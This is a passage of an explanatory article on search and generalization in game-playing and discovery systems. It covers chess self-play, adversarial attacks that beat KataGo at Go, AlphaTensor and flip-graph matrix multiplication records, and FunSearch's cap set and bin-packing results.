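The penalty grows quickly if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that was likely under the original. It has almost no effect on moves that were already very unlikely. A second version swaps *p*₀ and *p*, which still keeps the new policy close to the original but makes it easier to drop moves.

After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. Accuracy on puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. The gains in playing strength were small. The best configuration gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and the researchers warn that picking the best of many configurations exaggerates this gain.

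The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. After training, the preferred version corrected 1,595 of these mistakes and the other version corrected 1,560. Whether training corrected a mistake depended heavily on the probability the original network had given the correct move.

| Probability of the correct move before training | Positions | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
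| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

The correct move had been the network's second choice in 71% of the positions, and training corrected the network's choice in 29% of these. It did so in 11% of the positions where the correct move had ranked third, about 5% of those where it had ranked fourth or fifth, and none of the 186 where it had ranked lower. Miłosz and colleagues call this "near-miss promotion".

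They attribute this to the network's need to try a move before it can learn that the move is good. That is probably part of the reason, but the explanation is indirect, because the network was trained on positions from its own games and tested on puzzles. A simpler possibility is that brief training changes a policy only slightly, enough to reverse a close decision but not a clear one. The mistakes that training introduced also fit this explanation. Among more than 200,000 positions where the original network's first choice led its second by over 60 percentage points, training did not turn any correct answer into a wrong one.

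The 5% threshold is therefore not a general limit on what the network can learn. Even in this experiment, 0 successes in 390 positions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%. A longer run or a weaker penalty might correct more of these positions, though the run with no penalty shows the risk of losing other good moves.

Search makes such a difference because it can examine moves the program has never played. In the earlier example, a tree search reached a move with a prior probability of 1% within a single turn. A program that only samples from its policy plays such a move about once in every 100 similar positions, and each success raises the move's probability only a little.

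In the two chess experiments, self-play without search corrected 23% of the newer network's mistakes, while the search used in Leela's training found the right move in 99.4% of the older network's forgotten puzzles. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks and positions were different and the older network had already solved the forgotten puzzles at some layer. Still, both networks had ranked a winning move below their first choice, and search was far more reliable than self-play without search at moving it to first place.

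## Go positions that defeat superhuman programs

Search does not always correct a network's mistakes. KataGo misjudges some Go positions even after a billion simulations, although an amateur can see the right move. Self-play rarely produces these positions, so they are a good case for the functional test, which measures performance on unfamiliar kinds of position.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found these positions by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

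### Training an opponent against a frozen program

The attacking program trained by playing against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. It used AlphaZero's training cycle with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search had to predict KataGo's reply, it drew a move from KataGo's policy instead of its own. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

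The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search, eventually with 131,072 simulations per move.

The attacker first found a weakness in how KataGo ended games. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. The attacker won 99.9% of these games after training with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

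This weakness was easy to fix. The trick stopped working once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move, and a rule against passing early made the attacker lose every game. The researchers then added that rule and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

### The circular group

The empty points next to a group of stones are its *liberties*, and a player captures a group by filling the last of them. The new attacker first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which is often enough to win the game.

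In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started to enclose the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

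Wang and colleagues tested the attacker against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which dated from June 2022. The attacker always used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. But the researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 simulations, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

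The attacker plays Go badly. It ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. No single rating scale can describe these results, because the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice.

### Why the search sees the danger too late

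The evidence suggests that the error comes from how the network judges the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built two positions on a small board that differ by one stone, with Black winning in both. When the stone completed a ring, a program they had trained gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, even with 512 simulations. When they swapped the stone to break the ring, the program's estimate fell to 1.7%.

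David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again, which would make the group look safe. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers for complete and broken rings and found strong differences in a few places, mainly in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same places. These results show where the network treats rings differently but don't confirm that it counts liberties twice.

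Tree search relies on these values, so it has no basis for favoring a move that saves the ring when every line it explores ends in a position that the network wrongly rates as safe. The rating changes only when the search follows a line almost to the capture. AlphaGo's search had a similar problem after Lee Sedol's move 78, when it kept rating lost positions as good.

A few extra moves make the search much less likely to reach the end of a line. Suppose it gives each correct attacking move 5% of the simulations that reach that point, and each of KataGo's replies 50%. Each pair of moves then divides the number of simulations by 40, so a line of four moves gets one simulation in 1,600 and a line of eight gets one in 2.56 million. Even when a simulation reaches the end of the line, its one bad result has little effect on an average of thousands of good ones.

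More search helps against a given trap. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 simulations. The final version set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games where it searched less. When given 1 billion simulations in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

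### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the same attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the attacker predicted its opponents' moves using KataGo's network rather than their own, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People could apply the idea more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by other people. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be expected to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since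 used the method against several more programs.

The human wins show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find. They also show that several separately trained programs share the weakness.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original attacker was losing almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

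Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the December 2023 network. One used rings. The other led KataGo to give up two stones in an exchange where it needed to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. This second attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations but was much less effective with more search.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other attacker's from 91% to 0%. The researchers then trained another attacker, which built a larger ring and beat the May network in most games.

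They also tried a more systematic defence. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo network could beat the first eight attackers but not the ninth. The table shows how the best ring attacker did against each defended network.

| Defended network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins with more search |
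|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 35% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

For December 2023, the second figure comes from the attacker trained against the May 2024 network, because it did better at high search than the attacker trained against the December 2023 network. The attackers also had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rising figures do not show that KataGo's defences got worse.

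The nine rounds did provide some protection. A new attacker that had not taken part in them won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The defence lowered playing strength in ordinary games by about 107 Elo points.

The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs mostly used *convolutional* networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. In a 2023 discussion, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one commenter asked whether this design caused the weakness. To test this, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a transformer from scratch, since transformers can connect distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. The weakness appeared early in training and tended to grow as the program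 became stronger.

Convolution is therefore not the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI, suggests self-play as a possible cause. This seems plausible because when KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides evaluate a ring as safe, so neither is likely to attack it and the mistake goes unpunished. Silver expected more self-play to fix AlphaGo's delusions, but KataGo still had this flaw in 2022 after about 57 million training games.

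KataGo has changed since these tests. Larger networks began to appear in May 2024, and in 2026 the program added support for transformers, which can play better with the same amount of computation. Neither change is a specific defence against rings, and the earlier transformer gives little reason to expect a new design to be enough. But Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks, so their results do not show how vulnerable the KataGo of 2026 is. Shin Jinseo's wins in the 2026 handicap match do not show this either, since he apparently did not use this kind of attack.

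The defences give the clearest evidence about generalization. A person who learns to stop one ring attack has learned almost enough to stop them all, because the attacks look so similar. KataGo learned to stop each attack it trained on but still lost when the ring was larger or the group inside had a different shape. It probably learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. In chess, training AlphaZero on one Penrose fortress likewise helped it little with another.

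### Is a frozen opponent a fair test?

One objection is that any player would show weaknesses if an opponent could practise against a frozen copy of it a million times, which no one has done to a human champion. The attacker can also look up KataGo's likely replies, while KataGo cannot learn from a loss. Wang and colleagues partly accept this objection because no program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, so every program must have weak spots.

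The objection is a good reason not to conclude that KataGo is weaker than people at Go. Its results in ordinary games still stand, and a champion who lost to a ring once would probably watch for it in the next game. A program that kept learning during a series of games might do the same. In the nine-round experiment, training the defender to stop known attacks took about one-eighteenth as much computing power as training the attackers to find new ones.

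But the objection does not explain why the mistakes are so simple. Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an observer who knows everything chooses a moment in the game and hands the decision to an ordinary player. If the player would reliably do much better than the program, without being told what happens next, the program fails the test. KataGo would not fail if an attacker beat it by finding deep errors, because an ordinary player could not correct them. It fails because an amateur would save the ring almost every time.

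The computing power used for the attacks also matters, because an attacker that used as much as KataGo might simply become an equally good player, and winning half its games would then reveal no special weakness. The original ring attacker used 14% as much as KataGo and still played like a beginner. This argument is weaker for the transformer, because adapting the attacker to it took about 73% as much computing power as training the transformer. However, Pelrine also beat the transformer, and he did so without training a program against it.

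By the functional test, KataGo therefore generalizes well to an enormous number of new positions like those that arise in self-play. It can fail badly on positions just outside that range, such as those with rings of stones, even when they follow the same rules and are easy for people.

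## AlphaTensor and the search for faster matrix multiplication

KataGo could lose to a ring of stones because its search relied on a network that misjudged the ring. AlphaTensor can't fail in this way, because exact arithmetic can show whether a method for multiplying matrices is correct. People have worked on the same problem by hand, with random walks and with language models, which makes it possible to ask how much AlphaTensor needed its network.

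### Strassen's seven multiplications

The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries, each a sum of *n* products, so the standard method takes *n*³ multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top right entry is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and the four entries together take eight multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method, in the form used by Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, starts with these products:

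- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The rest is addition and subtraction:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Multiplying out the second line gives m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave the correct entry.

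The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it doesn't help with a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices, but it saves work on large ones. We can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat each block as an entry. Multiplying two blocks takes much more work than adding them, and we can apply the method again inside each block. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds of halving reduce the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. For *n* × *n* matrices, the work grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81, instead of 3.

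Swapping two blocks usually changes their product. Strassen's method still works for blocks because it always keeps the *a*s to the left of the *b*s.

### Splitting a tensor into simple parts

A *tensor* here is a three-dimensional array of numbers. The tensor for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices is 4 × 4 × 4, with one dimension for the entries of each input matrix and one for the entries of the result. It has a 1 wherever the product of two input entries is part of the sum for an entry of the result, such as at (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂), and a 0 everywhere else. It has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the standard method.

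The simplest tensors come from three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*. The number at place (*i*, *j*, *k*) is *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*w*ₖ. Each of Strassen's products corresponds to one such tensor, in which *u* gives the combination of *a*s, *v* gives the combination of *b*s, and *w* shows which entries of the result include the product. For example, m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) is added to c₁₂ and c₂₂. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, its lists are *u* = (1, 0, 0, 0), *v* = (0, 1, 0, −1) and *w* = (0, 1, 0, 1).

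This part has four nonzero entries. Only the one at (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂) belongs in the target, so other parts have to cancel the remaining three. In the check above, m₅ cancelled one of them.

Strassen's seven parts add up to the whole tensor. Any split of the tensor into *R* parts gives a method with *R* multiplications, and every method of this kind comes from such a split. The smallest possible *R* is the tensor's *rank*. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Mathematicians have proved that six multiplications are not enough for 2 × 2 matrices. For 3 × 3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer give 23 as the fewest multiplications known to suffice and 19 as the best proven lower bound.

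### A game for one player

Fawzi and colleagues turned this splitting into a game. The state of the game is the tensor that remains to be split, starting with the full matrix multiplication tensor. In each move, the player chooses *u*, *v* and *w*, subtracts the resulting part and loses one point. The entries of the lists come from a small set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, or just 0 and 1 for arithmetic modulo 2. The game ends when only zeros remain or the player reaches a move limit. In the second case, the player loses further points based on an upper estimate of how many parts the remaining tensor would need.

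Playing Strassen's seven parts would score −7. Any game that ends with all zeros gives a correct method, because the subtracted parts must add up to the original tensor.

The game is hard to search because it has so many possible moves. For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, each of a move's three lists has 16 entries, so there are about 65,535³, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible moves, compared with about 250 in Go. Since no network could output a probability for each one, AlphaTensor's policy network generates a move piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence. The tree search draws a sample of these moves at each new position and uses each move's share of the sample as its prior in the selection rule. AlphaGo's search would try every legal move if it ran long enough, but AlphaTensor's search can only choose among the sampled moves.

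The order of the moves does not affect the result. A player could subtract the same 47 parts in about 10⁵⁹ orders, so the search merges sequences that lead to the same tensor.

The value network predicts a range of possible final scores, and the search uses the average of the best quarter. This optimistic estimate would be risky against an opponent who could punish mistakes, but AlphaTensor has no opponent, and finding one excellent game matters more than playing many decent ones.

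AlphaTensor learned from a mix of synthetic examples and its own games, not from human methods. Building a tensor from known parts is much easier than splitting one into parts, so the researchers created the examples by generating 5 million random sets of parts and adding up each set. They then trained the network to recover the parts from the total.

The researchers also had AlphaTensor play in about 100,000 different *bases*. A change of basis rewrites the tensor in new coordinates without changing its rank. Success in any one basis is enough, since the researchers can convert the answer back. Using many bases adds variety. It also helps get around the small set of allowed numbers, because a method that uses a 3 in one basis may use only 1s and 2s in another.

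Training took about a week, with 64 cores of Google's specialised chips updating the network and 1,600 other processes playing the games.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, where Strassen's method applied twice takes 7² = 49. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the number from 98 to 96. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. It also rediscovered Strassen's method and the 23-multiplication method for 3 × 3 matrices that Julian Laderman published in 1976.

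For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found no method with fewer than 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods with 49. People had previously known only Strassen's method applied twice. The researchers combined AlphaTensor's methods for small matrices to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

In one case, researchers extended what AlphaTensor had found. In a *skew-symmetric* matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found methods for multiplying such a matrix by a list of *n* numbers, for *n* from 3 to 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in these methods and proved that it works for every *n*, using (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 multiplications. For *n* = 100 that is 5,049, while the earlier method needed roughly *n*², or 10,000.

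Fawzi and colleagues also changed the reward to include a method's running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor then found methods that used more additions than Strassen's but ran faster, because the chip's software could combine the operations efficiently. Methods tuned for one type of chip did less well on another.

Training on the random examples and the real problem together worked substantially better than training on either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the matrix multiplication tensor. Training one system on many matrix sizes also worked better than training on a single size. These comparisons show that the network learned something general about splitting tensors, but not how much it contributed compared with the tree search.

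### Random walks without a neural network

Kauers and Moosbauer soon responded with more 47-multiplication methods for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 and a 95-multiplication method for 5 × 5 matrices, one multiplication fewer than AlphaTensor's needed. They used no neural network or other learned model.

Their method starts from a complete, correct scheme and changes it a little at a time. The basic step, called a *flip*, applies to two parts that share a factor. In ordinary algebra it is

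*abc* + *ab*′*c*′ = *a*(*b* + *b*′)*c* + *ab*′(*c*′ − *c*)

Multiplying out the right side produces an extra *ab*′*c* in the first term, which the second term cancels. The number of parts stays the same. After enough flips, two parts may share two factors, and then they merge into one, because *abc* + *abc*′ = *ab*(*c* + *c*′). Kauers and Moosbauer call this a *reduction*, and it saves a multiplication. A reduction can also involve more than two parts. In the *flip graph*, each scheme is a node and each flip or reduction is a link.

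The program makes flips at random and takes a reduction when it finds one. Reductions are rare, but the program found enough of them to match the best known method for every matrix format up to 5 × 5 and to beat it in four cases.

A random walk can still get stuck among schemes that offer no reduction. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) added a step that splits one part into two. This adds one multiplication to the scheme, but the walk can then move on from where it was stuck. Moosbauer and Michael Poole later restricted the walk to symmetric schemes, a much smaller space, and reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2.

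*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest version so far, which makes over a billion steps a second on one graphics processor. Starting from the standard method for 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 64 multiplications, it reached 47 in all ten runs, after 78 seconds on average. With an improved kind of flip, the average was 40 seconds. The researchers also proved that flips and splits can turn any scheme modulo 2 into any other, so the best scheme can be reached from any starting point, though the path may be too long to find.

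The search is harder for larger matrices. Starting from the standard method for 7 × 7 matrices, which uses 343 multiplications, the program only got down to about 335 in five minutes. Medley and colleagues set a record of 245 for that size, three fewer than the previous best, but they used a long-running search that kept restarting from the best schemes it had found. They did not keep track of how much computing this took.

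### 48 multiplications, and what counts as one

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices works only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and pairs of unwanted terms can cancel instead of adding up as they would with ordinary numbers. The record for ordinary numbers stayed at 49 until 2025, when AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, as Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. AlphaEvolve's language models rewrote a program that searches for methods by numerical optimisation, and that program found the new method.

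The restriction to complex numbers mattered in practice because complex coefficients turn real inputs into complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, which would eliminate the saving. Later work removed this restriction. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a method that also uses 48 multiplications but has only ordinary fractions as coefficients. Some of them are quarters, so the method as written does not work modulo 2, where dividing by 4 means dividing by zero.

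People had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications decades earlier, under looser rules. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but two of them can be reused. The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so one calculation is enough for the whole row of the result. Similarly, one calculation of y₁y₂ is enough for a whole column. Each of the 16 entries then needs two multiplications of its own, or 32 in all. The four rows and four columns need two each, which brings the total to 48. Two years later, Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

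Before AlphaEvolve, Winograd's identity could already multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of numbers with 48 multiplications. But it assumes that xy = yx, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrix blocks, so it cannot be applied recursively to lower the exponent for large matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works recursively, and it was the first such method to improve on Strassen's 49 multiplications for complex numbers.

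### The records in late 2026

The table shows the fewest multiplications known for methods that also work on blocks.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Late 2026 | Source of the current record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | Any | 23 | 23 | 23 | Laderman, 1976 |
| 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 4 | Complex | 49 | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve |
| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 | Flip graph with symmetry |

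The 3 × 3 record of 23 multiplications has stood for 50 years. Researchers have found other methods that also use 23 multiplications and have reduced the number of additions. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a series of papers that lowered the additions from 60 to 52. Flip graphs have also been applied to larger formats. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) covers sizes up to 16 and, for example, reduces the number of multiplications for 9 × 9 matrices from 498 to 486.

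A method that multiplies *n* × *n* matrices with *R* multiplications gives an exponent of log*ₙ* *R* when applied recursively to blocks. For 4 × 4 matrices, 49 multiplications give an exponent of about 2.807, 48 give 2.792 and 47 give 2.777. Theorists had long known of methods with much lower exponents, about 2.371 by 2024, but these are faster only for matrices too large to multiply in practice.

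In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the matrix multiplication exponent for complex numbers is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The model proved this without constructing an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the argument offers "no competitive finite matrix size". Other researchers soon built on it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound in every number system with the usual four operations.

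In November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. The computer-checked version covers methods that do not use division, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. For those methods, the long-run exponent is exactly 9/4. The paper's full theorem also allows division and shows that at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed. For 4 × 4 matrices, that minimum is only 12, fewer than the 16 needed to produce 16 independent entries. The proof therefore does not settle whether 4 × 4 matrices can be multiplied with fewer than 47 or 48 multiplications.

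### How much the network was needed

The random walks show that reaching 47 multiplications does not require a learned model, but AlphaTensor's search still needed its network to find moves worth examining. A player choosing at random among the game's 2.8 × 10¹⁴ moves would have no realistic chance of reducing the tensor to zero.

Kauers and Moosbauer made the network unnecessary by changing the problem. AlphaTensor builds a method from scratch, and the method is incomplete until the last move. In the flip graph, every step leads from one correct method to another, and the exact number of multiplications is always known. Because the mathematicians built this into the steps, the program can choose them without guidance.

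The researchers, and those who continued their work, also had to choose good settings. Medley and colleagues' program tries a set number of times to find a flip before it splits a part instead. With one round of attempts, it never reached 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. With two rounds, it took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 47 in a small test.

AlphaTensor deserves credit for being the first to improve on Strassen's 49, which had stood for more than 50 years. Kauers and Moosbauer were responding to its published result, so they knew that 47 was possible and that the problem was worth revisiting. But that cannot explain their 95 for 5 × 5 matrices, which nobody had reached before. The comparison is also uncontrolled, since the systems ran on very different hardware and AlphaTensor could optimize for other goals, such as speed on a particular chip.

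Once someone has devised the right steps, a search for faster matrix multiplication can start from a solution already known to work, with an exact count of how much better it could be. Go has no equivalent, such as a half-finished game already known to be won. No Go program has reached a professional level by making blind changes, and it is hard to see how one could. AlphaTensor's network learned to choose moves within a game that people had designed, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models worked on the search procedure itself, the part that Kauers and Moosbauer had worked out by hand.

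## Searching over programs with a language model: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that build or search for the desired object, such as a set of points or a way to pack circles. The cap set problem, FunSearch's best-known test, shows why this can work better than searching for the object directly.

### The cap set problem

A *cap set* is a set of points with no three on a line, and the cap set problem is to find the largest one. Each point has *n* coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic is modulo 3, so lines wrap around the edges of the grid. Three different points lie on a line exactly when each coordinate either has the same value in all three or takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order.

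In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, such as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). None of these contains a 2, so any three on a line would have to agree in both coordinates, which would make them the same point.

A cap set in this grid cannot have five points. Each of the three rows can hold at most two points of a cap set, so five would have to be split 2, 2 and 1. One point, P, would then be alone in its row. Four lines pass through P and together cover the whole grid. One is P's row, which contains no other chosen point, so the other four chosen points lie on the remaining three lines. Two of them must therefore be on the same line through P, which puts three chosen points on one line.

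Taking every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 gives a cap set of 2^*n* points in *n* dimensions, but this is rarely the largest possible. It gives 8 points in three dimensions, where the largest cap set has 9, and 256 in eight dimensions, where the record before FunSearch was 496. The search space is too large to try every possibility. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put it at around 3^1,600 in eight dimensions.

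### Why search for a program

A list of 512 points in eight dimensions contains 4,096 numbers, and changing one of them usually breaks the set or achieves nothing. Editing a short program that generates the list can change hundreds of points at once and keep them in a pattern. Searching among short programs therefore tends to find objects with a simple structure, and many of the best known objects in mathematics have one. For a related problem, FunSearch found a set of more than 200,000 vectors that a few lines of code can generate.

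Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that a call to a language model takes far more computation than a small change to a list or a graph, so the method is worthwhile only if it needs far fewer attempts. They suggest that it often does, because many of the messy, mediocre solutions that trap an ordinary search may not correspond to any simple program.

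### One round of FunSearch

1. **The skeleton.** The researchers write a fixed program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. FunSearch can change only the function that assigns the priorities. At first, this function gives every point the same priority. If ties go to the first point in numerical order, the result is the set of 0s and 1s described above. A poor function produces a small cap set, but never an invalid one.
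2. **The parents.** FunSearch keeps several separate populations of functions, called *islands*. It picks an island at random and draws two functions from it. Functions with identical scores on every test form a group, and the chance of choosing group *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*). If *T* were 8, a group that scores 496 would be about seven times as likely as one that scores 480. FunSearch lowers *T* as an island fills up, which favours the best groups more strongly, and periodically resets it. Within a group, it favours shorter functions.
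3. **The rewrite.** The prompt shows the two parents, with the weaker one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. Then comes the first line of version 2, and the language model writes the rest. Two parents worked better than one, and adding more helped little. The model was Codey, a Google model trained on code, which the researchers chose for speed rather than quality.
4. **The evaluator.** It runs the new function and measures the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or return something invalid.
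5. **The islands.** The new function joins its parents' island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving one. This limits the damage when an island gets stuck on a mediocre idea.

Four out of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 25% chance of finding one. The results took about a million samples from the model.

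The previous record came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. The researchers gave FunSearch no method for combining cap sets, and its program built the new set of 512 points from scratch. The program checks whether coordinates at equal distances from the two ends of a point's list have the same value. This check helped the researchers work out a simple description of the set by hand, and they noticed that part of its structure resembles the Hill cap, a known set of 112 points that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

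Reading the code mattered even more for a related question, which is how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. A cap set of *c* points in *n* dimensions shows that the growth rate per dimension is at least *c*^(1/*n*), which is about 2.181 for the new set. A more indirect method had already proved a rate of 2.2180, and FunSearch raised this to 2.2184. The researchers then saw that the winning program treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the three coordinates within any one group left the resulting object unchanged. They restricted the search to objects with this kind of symmetry, and the rate rose to 2.2202. More than 80% of the total gain therefore came after people had read the program and changed the search. (The proven upper limit is 2.756, so a large gap remains.)

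### Packing items into bins

FunSearch also searched for a rule for *online bin packing*, in which items arrive one at a time and must go into bins of fixed size. Two common rules are *first fit*, which uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which uses the fullest bin that still has room.

Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 38 and 70 units left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 8 that may never be filled. FunSearch's rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise, they usually put the item where it leaves more usable space, which here is the second bin.

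The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which assumes that all the items are known in advance.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest problems | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, largest problems | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated workloads, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated workloads, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

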